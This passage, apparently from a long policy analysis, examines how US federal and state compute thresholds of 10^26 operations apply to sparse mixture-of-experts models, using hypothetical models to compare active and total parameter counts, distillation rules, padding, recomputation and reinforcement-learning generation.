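Model C drops below the threshold in the first column, and model B rises above it in the last. Model A stays below it in all three. Even A's total-parameter count would fall to 6 × 10^25 if a developer counted each pair as one operation, so someone who wanted A covered would need to show both that total parameters count and that each pair counts as two operations.

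SB 53 and the RAISE Act have no such note. Counting a multiplication and an addition as two operations is still the natural reading there, because they are two mathematical operations even if the chip performs them in one instruction, and because nearly everyone who publishes such counts uses two. Little supports the three-operation reading beyond the literal text of a revoked order. Still, the state definitions leave a factor of two to convention, while the department thought it worth specifying in writing.

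The note also fits the performed-operations reading rather well. It describes how to count "one multiply-accumulate computation", so the count is of computations, and an expert that receives no token adds none.

### "At least tens of billions of parameters"

The federal texts measure a model's size in one place. Both the order and the proposed rule define a dual-use foundation model as one that "contains at least tens of billions of parameters". This clause naturally refers to total parameters, because a model contains its idle experts as well as its active ones. The idle experts are stored in the weights file and take up memory, and anyone who downloads the file can count them.

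Arcee's Trinity Large, an open-weight model that is small by frontier standards, shows how much the size test can differ from the operation count. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* lists 400 billion total parameters, of which the model uses 13 billion for each token. The model passes the size test many times over if all its parameters count, but would probably fail if only the active ones do, since few people would call 13 billion "tens of billions". It would be odd to say that a model with 400 billion parameters doesn't contain tens of billions of them, so the total has to be the right figure here.

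The 10^26 test depends on the 13 billion parameters active for each token. At 6 × 13 billion operations per token, Arcee would have needed about 1,300 trillion training tokens to reach the threshold, more than sixteen times the 80 trillion in the invented model C. If all 400 billion parameters counted, about 42 trillion tokens would be enough.

So a model can have a large number of parameters and still fall far below the operations threshold, which counts the computation used in training. If Arcee trained the same model for twice as long, it would double the operations without changing the number of parameters.

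This difference also counts against the as-if reading. The order's definition of a dual-use foundation model refers to the model's size, so section 4.2(b) could have done the same, but it refers to the computing power used in training and leaves out parameters. California and New York define "model weight" as a numerical parameter, so their legislators could also have included parameters in the threshold, but they use the term in connection with stolen or leaked weights instead.

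### How people who count treat sparse models

Outside guidance shows what an informed reader would take "operations" to mean, though it cannot bind a court. Epoch AI gives the most explicit method, which counts only the active experts of a mixture-of-experts model.

Epoch AI also says that its "confident" estimates can be off by a factor of three in either direction, and its "likely" estimates by a factor of ten. The choice between active and total parameters changes model A's count by a factor of twenty, so using the wrong one would distort the estimate more than a fairly rough guess about the rest of the training run. Recomputation, padding and number formats can also affect a count, but seldom by anything near a factor of twenty.

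*Measuring Training Compute*, the Frontier Model Forum guidance that US developers are most likely to cite, is less direct. It never uses the term "active parameters" and mentions mixture-of-experts models only in its 5 percent allowance for shortcuts such as leaving out the router.

Even so, the guidance is hard to reconcile with counting all parameters. The Forum treats the total number of operations as the main driver of capability, and accepts either a formula based on the model's architecture or an estimate from chip time. Neither method counts operations for idle experts unless someone enters the wrong parameter count. It would also make little sense to set a 5 percent tolerance for the router while allowing a choice that would raise A's total by 1,900 percent. The most likely reason the Forum doesn't address the question is that its members, who build these models, saw nothing to discuss,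 though saying so would have helped other readers.

The European Union's AI Act has a lower threshold and its own definitions, so it is useful only for comparison. In an annex on counting, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe an estimate from a model's architecture as an estimate of "the number of operations performed". The general method multiplies the number of passes through the model by the operations in each full pass. For a sparse model, a full pass involves only the experts that run.

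The same annex gives the formula 6 × P × D, where P is the total number of parameters, but the Commission offers it only for "some dense" language models, in which total and active parameters are the same. The formula therefore does not imply that unused experts count. The Commission gives no separate formula for mixture-of-experts models, and a provider may choose any method that it judges accurate to within 30 percent. For model A, an estimate based on total parameters would fall far outside that margin.

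### What commenters asked for in 2024

The department invited comments on its proposed thresholds until October 11, 2024, and two trade associations asked for clearer counting rules. The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA, 2024) pointed out that developers calculate computing differently and asked for "a baseline degree of consistency". The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2024) wanted consistent guidance on measuring and reporting computing, found the definition of a training run unclear, and asked the department to list the activities companies would not have to report. Both associations recommended the Frontier Model Forum's principles.

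Neither letter mentions mixture-of-experts models, and MIRI's doesn't either. Adopting the Forum's principles would have helped developers of sparse models somewhat, by confirming that the aim was to count operations and by excusing them from counting the router. But the principles don't mention idle experts.

MIRI wanted the department to ask companies about new training techniques and model architectures, among other things. Officials might have learned from the answers how much of the industry had moved to sparse designs, and whether the 10^26-operation threshold still picked out the models they cared about. But the department would have sent its questions only to companies that had notified it of a training run above the threshold or of a large computing cluster. If the developer of model A counted the operations its chips performed, it would have received questions only if it had a large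 enough cluster or another, bigger training run.

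## How does the export control's counting note apply to a sparse model?

Under the export control's counting note, a developer most likely counts only the experts that process each token. But the note gives more support than the other texts do to the opposite view, that the unused experts count too. Only under this note can a model's count also include the training of another model whose outputs it learned from. The Commerce Department never enforced entry 4E091, which contains the note. Still, a court or regulator applying the state laws might consult the note, because it is the most detailed official explanation in the four texts of how to count training operations.

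The entry's heading covers the parameters of a model trained with "10^26 or more" operations. The heading is the binding text, so strictly speaking the entry applied to a model trained with exactly 10^26. In its introduction to the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security usually wrote "more than" instead. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* also uses "more than", while Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* uses "or more".

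### The worked example

Technical Note 2 defines operations as the mathematical operations used for pretraining and any later training, such as fine-tuning. Collecting and curating the training data doesn't count. The exporter must include the operations "required to perform all steps" of training, including the forward and backward passes "for all relevant layers, pooling, and convolutions". This applies "regardless of the implementation and hardware limitations".

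Pooling and convolutions come from image-recognition networks. Pooling condenses neighboring values into one, and a convolution slides a small filter across the image. The list mentions neither attention nor routing, so the drafters were probably not thinking about mixture-of-experts models.

The note then gives the example of a model with a single densely connected layer, in which every input feeds every output. With I inputs and O outputs, the layer has N = I × O parameters. The note counts 2N operations for the forward pass and 4N for the backward pass on each piece of training data, which gives the standard estimate of 6ND for a data set of size D. Like the proposed reporting rule, it counts a multiply-accumulate as two operations. The example leaves out the operations that update the parameters, which "all steps" could include, but there are too few of them to matter.

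### From a dense layer to a mixture-of-experts layer

Suppose a mixture-of-experts layer receives each token as a vector of 8,000 numbers. It has 128 experts, of which the router picks four for each token, and one shared expert that processes every token. To stay close to the note's example, let each expert be a single densely connected layer with 8,000 inputs and 8,000 outputs, so it has 64 million parameters. Real experts contain two or three such layers, and the same arithmetic applies to each.

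The router comes first. It is a small densely connected layer with 8,000 inputs and one output for each of the 128 experts, so it has about 1 million parameters. Scoring all 128 experts takes about 6 million operations per token.

Each chosen expert then does the same calculation as the layer in the note's example. Each expert takes 6 × 64 million = 384 million operations per token, so the four take 1,536 million. The shared expert adds 384 million. Multiplying the four outputs by their router weights and adding them up takes fewer than 200,000 operations, which the table leaves out.

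| Part of the layer | Parameters | Operations per token, chosen experts only | Operations per token, all experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Router | 1 million | 6 million | 6 million |
| Shared expert | 64 million | 384 million | 384 million |
| 128 routed experts | 8,192 million | 1,536 million | 49,152 million |
| Total | 8,257 million | 1,926 million | 49,542 million |

The totals differ by a factor of about 26. The factor is usually smaller for a whole model, because attention runs for every token and adds the same amount to both totals.

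Applied to each part of the model, the note's formula does not give the larger figure, even though N in its example is the total number of learned parameters. The example also includes D, the amount of data on which the layer trains, and each expert trains on only part of the data. Model A uses 4 of its 128 experts for each of 20 trillion tokens, so the average expert processes 625 billion tokens. Each expert has about 7.7 billion parameters, so the formula gives about 2.9 × 10^22 operations per expert, or 3.7 × 10^24 for all 128. The always-on parts have about 19 billion parameters and process all 20 trillion tokens, which adds 2.3 × 10^24. The total is 6 × 10^24, the same as the active-parameter count.

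This works even if the router sends far more tokens to some experts than to others. Each token goes to four experts, so the tokens received by all the experts add up to four times the size of the data set. An exporter can therefore include every parameter of model A in 6ND and still get 6 × 10^24, as long as D for each expert is the number of tokens that expert received.

### Is a skipped expert "relevant"?

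That calculation assumes that a skipped expert is not among the "relevant layers" for the token that skipped it. The note doesn't define "relevant".

The best argument for counting skipped experts relies on the words "regardless of the implementation". One can write the output of a mixture-of-experts layer as a sum over all 128 experts, each multiplied by a router weight, where 124 of the weights are zero. Described this way, every expert is part of the calculation for every token, and leaving out the zero terms is a programming shortcut that doesn't change the result. An exporter who must ignore the implementation would then have to count the skipped operations.

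Convolutions strengthen this argument. Fast methods can compute a convolution with fewer multiplications than its textbook definition involves, and the phrase presumably prevents an exporter from subtracting that saving. The same reasoning suggests that an exporter shouldn't be able to subtract the saving from a shortcut in an expert layer.

Routing is part of the model's design. Engineers, including Tao and colleagues, define sparse layers by a router that selects a few experts and sends each token only to them. Raising the number of chosen experts from 4 to 128 produces a different model with different outputs, whereas switching to a faster convolution routine leaves the model the same. A program that ran all 128 experts and multiplied 124 of the outputs by zero would give the same result as the normal one, but no step of the training "required" the extra work.

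On this reading, "regardless of the implementation" also means that a developer with wasteful software doesn't have to count the wasted operations. If a developer ran every expert and threw away most of the outputs, the ordinary wording of the other texts would require it to count everything its chips did. Under the note, model A would stay at 6 × 10^24. The reference to hardware limitations has a similar effect. Some training software gives each expert a fixed amount of memory per batch and drops the tokens that don't fit. An exporter should probably count those tokens as if their experts had processed them. The active-parameter count already includes them because it assumes four experts for every token.

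Other parts of the entry also support counting only the chosen experts. Technical Note 3 forbids counting any "actual training 'operation'" twice, which suggests that the drafters meant operations that are actually performed. They used different words, "the number needed", for a hypothetical count in an exclusion for less capable models.

The bureau's reasons for the threshold support the same reading. It declined to control models below 10^26 operations because foreign developers already offered such models, and it argued that nobody could train a model above that level without advanced chips, whose export it also controlled. Christopher Kanan, an AI researcher at the University of Rochester, estimated in an online discussion of the rule that 10^26 operations would take more than 70,000 of NVIDIA's H100 chips running for a month. At the same efficiency, model A would need about 4,200 chips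 for a month. A foreign laboratory with that many chips could train its own version of A, so restricting the export of A's weights would achieve little. Another participant in the discussion defended the threshold on the ground that other countries can make their own models when training them takes little computing.

The active-parameter count is the better reading of the note, though by a smaller margin than under the ordinary wording. The words "used", "required" and "actual" all fit it, and only "regardless of the implementation" is hard to reconcile with it. Purpose alone doesn't decide the question, because the bureau also cared about what models can do, and A may be more capable than its operation count suggests. Counting total parameters gives 1.2 × 10^26 operations, which is over the threshold, so A's developer would have been wise to ask the bureau for an official classification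 before sending the weights abroad.

### When another model's training counts

Technical Note 3 covers model-generated data and can change A's position. It applies when more than ten percent of the training operations involve unpublished data from a single "data-generation model". The exporter must then add the operations used to generate that data. If the data-generation model's weights are unpublished, the exporter must also add all the operations used to train it.

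Suppose A's developer distills part of A from a closed model, here called the teacher, that took 2 × 10^26 operations to train. The teacher uses 500 billion parameters per token, and it writes 3 trillion of A's 20 trillion training tokens. These tokens account for 15 percent of A's training operations, so the note applies. The count has three parts:

- A's own training took 6 × 10^24 operations.
- The teacher generated the data using only forward passes, which take two operations per parameter per token, so this took 2 × (5 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^12) = 3 × 10^24 operations.
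- Training the teacher took 2 × 10^26 operations.

The total is 2.09 × 10^26, about 35 times A's own count and more than twice the threshold. Exporting A to any country would have required a license unless an exception applied, and the bureau would have presumed against granting one for destinations outside a list of 18 low-risk ones.

Small changes in how the developer uses the teacher move A back below the threshold.

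| Source of A's generated data | Share of training | A's count |
|---|---|---|
| Closed teacher, data unpublished | 15 percent | 2.09 × 10^26 |
| Closed teacher, data unpublished | 9 percent | 6 × 10^24 |
| Closed teacher, data published | 15 percent | 6 × 10^24 |
| Open-weight teacher of the same size, data unpublished | 15 percent | 9 × 10^24 |

Under the ten percent limit, a developer that uses slightly less than 2 trillion generated tokens adds nothing to its count, while one that uses slightly more adds all of the teacher's training operations. A developer could also take A out of the entry by publishing the generated data first, but that would give competitors the same data.

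The choice between active and total parameters also affects how many operations the teacher adds to A's total. If the teacher were model B, counting only its active parameters would add 7.2 × 10^25 operations and bring A's total to about 7.9 × 10^25, which is below the threshold. Counting all of B's parameters would add 1.44 × 10^27 and put A far above it. If another company owns the teacher, A's developer may know neither figure, because companies that sell a closed model's answers online seldom publish how many operations went into training it.

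Fine-tuned variants and earlier saved versions of a model, called checkpoints, all count as the same data-generation model, so a developer can't stay under ten percent by splitting the work among versions of one teacher. The note is unclear when the teachers are different models. Suppose two unrelated closed models, trained with 2 × 10^26 and 3 × 10^26 operations, each supply 6 percent of A's training. Neither exceeds ten percent, so the note's opening sentence doesn't apply. But a later sentence covers "multiple models" used to generate data for more than ten percent of training, and requires the exporter to count only the training of the largest. If that sentence only limits the count when several teachers each exceed ten percent, A's count stays at 6 × 10^24. If it applies to their combined share, A's count is 3.06 × 10^26.

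If a teacher model had a teacher of its own, the exporter counts that earlier model's training too. Suppose a developer trains three models in succession with 4 × 10^25, 4 × 10^25 and 3 × 10^25 operations, keeps them all closed, and uses each one's outputs for a fifth of the next one's training. The last model's count is at least 1.1 × 10^26, although none of the three training runs came near the threshold. If one model teaches two others and both of those teach a fourth, the ban on double counting means the exporter counts the first model's training only once.

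The note's literal wording also covers reinforcement learning, because the model's own answers are unpublished data. A model and its checkpoints count as one data-generation model, so once reinforcement learning makes up more than ten percent of the operations, the forward passes that produced the answers count too. If the model trains once on each token it generated, these passes add about a third to the operations in the reinforcement learning stage.

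The bureau gave no reason for Technical Note 3 in its explanation of the entry. The likely reason is that a distilled model can acquire much of its teacher's ability with a small fraction of the operations, so counting only its own training would miss models that a security agency would worry about. Sparse models raise a similar worry because they too may be more capable than one would expect from their counts. The drafters wrote a long note on distillation, with a minimum share and a rule against double counting, but nothing comparable about idle experts. The current state laws have no comparable rule for teacher models, though New York's act as signed had a narrower clause on distillation.

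### Open-weight models and models built on them

The entry did not control published weights. The bureau knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10^26 operations when it issued the rule in January 2025. It also judged that the benefits of open weights, for instance to safety researchers and small companies building translation tools, outweighed the risks for now.

The entry did not control a closed model made by further training an open-weight one unless the additional training exceeded 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25 percent of the open model's training operations, whichever was higher. If model C, trained with 1.44 × 10^26 operations, were open-weight, the limit would be the 25 percent figure, 3.6 × 10^25. A company could add that much training and have a closed model with a total of 1.8 × 10^26 training operations that needed no license under this entry.

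The text doesn't specify what the 25 percent is a share of. If it is a share of the original and additional training combined, the limit on additional training for a model built on C rises to 4.8 × 10^25 operations. The original training is the more natural base. A related condition for approved overseas data centers, reproduced by CustomsMobile, limits fine-tuning to 25 percent "of the training operations of the original AI model".

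The bureau's introduction gives the fixed limit as 2 × 10^25, but the entry gives it as 2.5 × 10^25. The entry prevails, and its figure makes more sense because it is 25 percent of the 10^26 threshold. The discrepancy could affect only derivatives of open models trained with between 7.5 × 10^25 and 10^26 operations. Above that range, the 25 percent limit is at least as high as either fixed figure. Below it, additional training of up to 2.5 × 10^25 operations would not bring the total to 10^26. For example, if a company adds 2.2 × 10^25 operations to an open model trained with 8 × 10^25, the resulting model would be controlled under the introduction's figure but not under the entry's.

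### Closed models no better than the best open one

The last exclusion was meant to exempt closed models that are no more dangerous than models anyone can download. The bureau reasoned that someone who wants a model for hostile purposes has no incentive to steal one weaker than the best open model. Its introduction defines the exclusion by capability, saying it covers closed models "less powerful than the most powerful open-weight model".

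An exporter must identify the most advanced published model, as measured by "an aggregate of widely used benchmarks", and then work out how many operations it would take to train an equally capable model with the most efficient published methods. The entry doesn't control a closed model trained with fewer operations than that.

The effective threshold is the larger of 10^26 and the number needed. If the number needed is below 10^26, the exclusion has no effect, because every model it covers is already outside the entry.

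An efficient sparse model can easily have this effect. Suppose A is the best open-weight model in the world, and its developer has also published how to train it. The number of operations needed is then at most 6 × 10^24. Suppose also that a closed dense model was trained with 1.2 × 10^26 operations and scores below A on every benchmark. By the introduction's description, its weights can be exported without a license, and an adversary could already download the better model for free. But the entry requires a license from the Commerce Department for the closed model's weights, because 1.2 × 10^26 is not fewer than 6 × 10^24.

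Some of the largest open-weight models are sparse. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released with open weights in July 2026, is a mixture-of-experts model with 2.8 trillion parameters, according to the newsletter Latent Space (2026). The exclusion probably covered no models from the start, since the bureau knew of no open-weight model above 10^26 operations in January 2025.

The exclusion could still help exporters in one case, because it depends on published *methods*, and a developer can release a model's weights while keeping the training recipe secret. If nobody else knew how to train a sparse model as good as A, the most efficient published method might be to train a dense one, which could take more than 10^26 operations. Closed models trained with between 10^26 operations and that figure would then not be controlled. Exporters would therefore benefit most when the developer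 of the best open model keeps its methods secret, and would lose that benefit if the developer published an efficient one. It seems very unlikely that the drafters intended this.

The exclusion ends by saying that, "To provide certainty", the number of operations needed "should not decrease with algorithmic improvements". Without this sentence, the number would keep falling. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026) explains that once a developer has demonstrated an AI capability, reproducing it tends to get cheaper as hardware and algorithms improve and knowledge spreads. Suppose C is the best open model, the number needed is 1.44 × 10^26, and a company exports a closed model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 operations under the exclusion. If the computing needed halves every eight months, the rate MIRI cited in its 2024 comment, the number would fall to 3.6 × 10^25 after sixteen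 months, and the company's model would need a license. Easier reproduction would therefore bring more models under control, even though it makes controlling them less useful. The sentence prevents this by keeping the number at 1.44 × 10^26.

If the number starts at 6 × 10^24 because the best open model is A, this sentence only stops it from falling further, and the exclusion still covers no models. The sentence also seems to conflict with the reference to the "most efficient" published methods, which themselves result from algorithmic improvements. The most likely way to reconcile the two is to use the best methods known when a given open model comes out and never lower the result afterward.

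The case is harder if, after C, someone publishes a more capable sparse model that took only 5 × 10^25 operations to train. The exporter might need to calculate a new, lower number because the most advanced published model has changed, or might keep the old number because the sentence rules out a reduction that comes only from better algorithms. Keeping the old number seems right, because a company that relied on the exclusion would otherwise lose it when competing open models improved, but an exporter would still have had to rely on the word "should".

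In practice, an exporter would have needed official help to find the number. The entry allowed it to ask the Bureau of Industry and Security for a classification, or to classify the model itself using the bureau's guidance or any technical opinions that the AI Safety Institute and the Energy Department had published. The questions and answers in the bureau's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) cover chip allocations and data centers and don't include a number.

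### Why the bureau counted operations, and how the public responded

The bureau based its choice on research into how model performance grows with scale. According to the bureau, performance depends largely on the number of parameters, the size of the data set and the amount of computing. Researchers disagree about whether parameters or data matter more, but they generally agree that more computing improves performance "given a fixed model architecture". The bureau added that developers set a "compute budget", a fixed number of operations, before they begin training.

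Under the condition about architecture, the consensus supports ranking A, B and C by operations, since they share a similar design. It doesn't support treating A as equal to a dense model trained with 6 × 10^24 operations, because their architectures differ. The bureau went further than the evidence it cited when it applied one threshold to both kinds of model. It knew that capability doesn't depend on operations alone, since it observed elsewhere in the rule that proprietary algorithmic advances had let closed-weight developers get more capability from the same computing. It promised to consider better measures if any became available.

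By mid-May 2025, the docket had 67 public comments, according to the Federal Register (2025). Much of the debate concerned chips. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025) asked for "a re-think" of the rule, and its detailed objections concerned country tiers, chip quotas and license exceptions. Anthropic's *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) supported the rule and asked for export restrictions on "certain model weights", but did not discuss the counting notes. It described performance as a function of a system's size, its training data and the computing used to train it. For a sparse model, "size" could mean total or active parameters.

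The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Comment on the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Framework* called the theft of model weights a potential "compute shortcut" for adversaries. On that view, the harm from a theft depends on how much training the thief avoids, which is consistent with counting the operations performed. A thief who steals model A, trained without a teacher, avoids 6 × 10^24 operations, and the idle experts add nothing to that saving. The same view gives some support to Technical Note 3, because a thief who steals a distilled A also gets part of what the teacher's training produced.

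MIRI's *Response to RFC on AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) came closest to addressing the last exclusion. It asked the bureau to account for algorithmic progress in future updates and recommended changing how the rule defines controlled models in relation to open-weight ones.

Kanan, who posted his comment in the online discussion, objected to the threshold itself. He thought 10^26 reflected what large language models would need under current methods, and that new algorithms and architectures could greatly reduce that need. Sparse models already achieve some of that reduction. He also pointed out that the rule ignored the computing a model uses after training to work through a problem. He wanted regulators to drop compute thresholds and focus on high-risk uses, as the Food and Drug Administration does with medical software.

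## Which other counting choices can move a sparse model across the line?

Recomputation, padding and generated text can each add 10% or more to a sparse model's operation count, and together they can raise model B's count above 10^26. B's count of 7.2 × 10^25 operations, which is based on active parameters, assumes that the training software does only the arithmetic the model requires. Real software often does more, so two developers who train identical models can get different totals.

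The executive order, the proposed reporting rule, SB 53 and the RAISE Act are most naturally read as counting the operations the chips performed, including wasted ones. The model-weight control counted the operations "required" for training, regardless of implementation, so it mostly excluded waste. None of these texts mentions padding or recomputation by name.

### Padding and dropped tokens

A router may send an expert 700 tokens from one batch and 1,500 from the next. Chips work best on blocks of a size known in advance, so some training programs give every expert a fixed number of slots. *Scaling Vision with Sparse Mixture of Experts* (2021), a paper on image models, sets the number this way:

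slots per expert = capacity ratio × tokens in the batch × experts per token ÷ number of experts

In a batch of 32,000 tokens, a model that uses 4 of its 128 experts per token sends each expert 1,000 tokens on average. With a capacity ratio of 1.25, each expert has 1,250 slots. An expert that receives 900 tokens fills the other 350 slots with zeros, and the chips multiply those zeros like any other numbers. An expert that receives 1,400 tokens processes 1,250 and drops 150, which continue through the model without that expert's contribution.

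The chips process every slot, full or empty, so the experts' arithmetic rises in proportion to the capacity ratio. If B divides its active parameters as A does, padding affects the roughly 123 billion that belong to the four chosen experts but not the roughly 77 billion that are always on.

| Capacity ratio | Operations to train B |
|---|---|
| 1 | 7.2 × 10^25 |
| 1.25 | 8.3 × 10^25 |
| 1.5 | 9.4 × 10^25 |
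| 2 | 1.16 × 10^26 |

B crosses the threshold at a ratio of about 1.63. Developers have used ratios in this range. *MegaBlocks* (2022) tested 1, 1.5 and 2, and cites earlier work in which some models needed ratios as high as 11 to avoid dropping any tokens. The extra slots improve quality. In the same tests, a model with a ratio of 1 reduced the error on held-out text by 0.15, while one that dropped no tokens reduced it by 0.26.

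Newer software can mostly avoid the trade-off by letting each expert process however many tokens it receives. Some padding remains because chips run more efficiently with certain block sizes, as NVIDIA's *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) explains. For instance, if the software rounds each expert's tokens up to a multiple of 128, it adds at most 127 slots per expert, a small share when experts receive thousands of tokens.

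Under the ordinary wording, padding counts because the chips perform the multiplications. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025), a proposal for counting standards, also treats operations on zeros as work the hardware carries out. The model-weight control would have excluded padding, since training does not require an expert to process an empty slot.

At a capacity ratio of 1, dropping tokens lowers the count only if the software also skips the empty slots that result. There are exactly as many slots as assignments of tokens to experts, so every assignment that a full expert drops leaves an empty slot at another expert. Unless the software skips those slots, the chips do the same amount of arithmetic as if no token had been dropped. If the software skipped them and dropped 5 percent of the assignments, B's count would fall by about 3 percent, to 7.0 × 10^25. B's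 developer could leave the skipped operations out of the count under the ordinary wording, but probably not under the model-weight control.

### Sending tokens to their experts

Before an expert can run, the software has to collect that expert's tokens from the batch. It can look up their positions in a table, which takes no multiplication. Some early programs instead multiplied the tokens by a matrix of zeros and ones that recorded the assignments, so that each slot ended up with the one token marked 1. *DeepSpeed-MoE* (2022), whose software uses a table, calculates that when each token goes to one of E experts, E − 1 of every E operations in that multiplication involve zeros.

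The number of operations the older method uses per token depends on how many tokens the software sorts at once. Suppose B has 80 layers and vectors of 8,000 numbers, and the software sorts 4,000 tokens at a time into 16,000 slots, four per token. To fill one slot, it multiplies all 4,000 tokens by zero or one and adds up the results, which takes 2 × 4,000 × 8,000 = 64 million operations. Filling all the slots takes about 1 trillion operations, or 256 million per token, and returning the experts' outputs takes the same number. Over 80 layers, this adds up to 41 billion operations per token, about a tenth of the 400 billion in B's forward pass. If the software sorted 40,000 tokens at a time, the sorting would take about as many operations as the rest of the forward pass.

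A developer who used the older method would have to count this arithmetic under the ordinary wording, but could lower its total by switching to a table without changing the finished model. Under the model-weight control, the choice of method would not have affected the total.

### Attention over long texts

The standard formula omits the operations attention uses to compare tokens. These operations make up a larger share of the total for a sparse model than for a dense one of the same total size, because skipping experts reduces the rest of the work while attention still runs for every token.

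Qwen3-235B, a sparse model from the Chinese company Alibaba, takes about five times as many operations per token on texts of 131,072 tokens as on texts of 4,096 tokens. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* gives NVIDIA's measurements of one type of chip's speed on this model, in both operations and tokens per second. Dividing operations by tokens gives about 739 billion operations per token for the longer texts and 148 billion for the shorter ones.

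Model B has more active parameters, so attention makes up a smaller share of its work. Epoch AI publishes a formula for the operations in an attention layer. Halved, because a language model compares each token only with earlier ones, and tripled to include the backward pass, it gives

extra operations per token = 6 × text length × vector length × layers

Counting attention adds 2.6 percent to B's basic estimate if the training texts are 8,000 tokens long, and 41 percent if they are 128,000. Developers usually save long texts for a late stage of training. If 3 trillion of B's 60 trillion tokens came in texts of 128,000 tokens and the rest in texts of 8,000, attention would add 3.2 × 10^24 operations, or 4.5 percent.

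These operations count under every text because the chips perform them and training requires them. Leaving them out would use up nearly all of the Frontier Model Forum's 5 percent allowance for shortcuts.

The European Commission seems to have misstated the test for when attention is negligible. A footnote to its guidelines treats attention as negligible if the model's number of parameters is much larger than one twelfth of the text length. Kaplan and colleagues, whom the Commission cites for the formula, used the length of the token's vector instead of the number of parameters. For texts of 128,000 tokens, one twelfth is about 10,700. B easily passes the Commission's test with 200 billion active parameters, but it fails the original test with a vector length of 8,000. It should fail, because attention adds 41 percent.

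### Recomputing intermediate results

The backward pass uses intermediate results from the forward pass, called activations, and storing them takes a great deal of memory. In one setup for DeepSeek-V3, a sparse model with 685 billion parameters, NVIDIA calculated a need for 199.5 gigabytes per chip, 131 of them for activations. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes. One remedy is to discard the activations and compute them again when the backward pass needs them. If the software recomputes everything, it runs the forward pass twice:

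2 (forward) + 2 (forward again) + 4 (backward) = 8 operations per parameter per token

This is a third more than the usual 6, and it raises B's count from 7.2 × 10^25 to 9.6 × 10^25.

Developers have more reason to avoid full recomputation with sparse models, because the experts are spread over many chips and repeating the forward pass means sending tokens between chips again. NVIDIA's software can instead recompute only the steps that take little computation but whose results take up a lot of memory, which adds less than 5 percent to the total computation. It can also move activations to the computer's main memory, which takes transfer time but adds no arithmetic.

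The Frontier Model Forum would exclude recomputation because it saves memory and doesn't make the model more capable. The European Commission excludes it too. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* would instead count all the computing a project uses, arguing that exclusions like this one create loopholes.

The Forum has the better policy argument. If recomputation counts, a safety law can cover a developer whose chips have less memory but not a better-equipped competitor that trains the same model. But that argument is hard to fit into the state statutes, which measure the computing power a developer used, because B's chips did perform the extra 2.4 × 10^25 operations. A developer that leaves idle experts out of the count because they perform no operations can't easily leave out recomputation, which does add operations.

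The proposed reporting rule has the same difficulty because it counts the operations a training run uses. The model-weight control avoided it because recomputation is a way of coping with limited memory, and exporters had to disregard "hardware limitations" under the counting note.

### Number formats

Developers can store and multiply numbers using 16, 8 or 4 bits each. Using fewer bits reduces precision, but it also saves memory and lets chips compute faster. The order and the state laws count "integer or floating-point operations" without mentioning bit length, and the Federal Register text of the proposed rule gives the same two kinds as examples. The Bureau of Industry and Security counted "mathematical operations" for model weights. Under all these texts, a 4-bit multiplication counts as much as a 16-bit one.

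There is little dispute that operations count equally whatever their precision. The Frontier Model Forum, the European Commission and Epoch AI all count them this way. The bureau could have written a different rule, since its score for chips multiplies speed by bit length. Under that weighting, a version of B trained entirely with 4-bit numbers would count for a quarter as much as a 16-bit version.

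The number format can still affect whether a developer reaches the threshold, because the same chip can perform more operations per second in a lower-precision format. In NVIDIA's tests, each GB200 chip trained DeepSeek-V3 at 857 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers and 1,048 trillion with an 8-bit format. At those speeds, a cluster that could perform 7.2 × 10^25 operations in three months with 16-bit numbers could perform 8.8 × 10^25 with the 8-bit format.

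### Text generated during reinforcement learning

Generating a token takes two operations per active parameter, and training on it takes six. In reinforcement learning, generation can still take more operations than training, because developers often generate many answers and train on only a few. If they keep one token in ten, generation takes 20 operations per active parameter for every 6 used in training.

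Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, written with contributors from Google DeepMind's policy newsletter, estimated in 2025 that compute for reasoning training, which relies heavily on reinforcement learning, was growing tenfold every three to five months, while pretraining compute was growing four- to fivefold a year.

Compute used for reinforcement learning counts toward the threshold under SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act. Generating answers is a step in reinforcement learning, and the model has nothing to learn from without them, so the compute used to generate them should count, even for answers that are later discarded. Neither statute mentions text that a developer generates in advance for pretraining, which has a weaker connection to the "original training run."

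The proposed reporting rule is less clear about whether generation counts. Its definition of training covers reinforcement learning, but a model arguably "learns" only when its parameters change. Epoch AI reads the executive order as not counting generated data. The model-weight control counted generation only above the ten percent limit.

The European Commission gives the most explicit instruction. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it must count the compute used to generate all 100, unless the data is publicly accessible. It does not have to count the compute used to train a separate model that grades the samples.

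### Model B above the threshold

Suppose B's 60 trillion training tokens include those used in reinforcement learning. During that stage, B generates 18 trillion tokens, and its developer keeps 1.8 trillion of them for training. Generating all 18 trillion takes 2 × (2 × 10^11) × (1.8 × 10^13) = 7.2 × 10^24 operations. The developer also uses full recomputation throughout training.

| Item | Operations added | Running total |
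|---|---|---|
| Basic estimate from active parameters | 7.2 × 10^25 | 7.2 × 10^25 |
| Full recomputation | 2.4 × 10^25 | 9.6 × 10^25 |
| Generating 18 trillion tokens | 7.2 × 10^24 | 1.03 × 10^26 |

On a literal reading of SB 53, B is a frontier model. If the developer could leave recomputation out of the count, as the Frontier Model Forum recommends, the total would be 7.9 × 10^25 operations and B would fall below the threshold. B would also fall below it if the developer had used a different memory setting in the training software and recomputed only the steps that take little compute, because the total would then be at most 8.3 × 10^25.

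Under the proposed reporting rule, B would also exceed the threshold if its stages form a single run and generation counts. Under the model-weight control, its count would have stayed at 7.2 × 10^25, because that control disregarded recomputation and counted generation only if training on the generated tokens took at least ten percent of the model's operations. Training on B's 1.8 trillion generated tokens took 3 percent of its operations.

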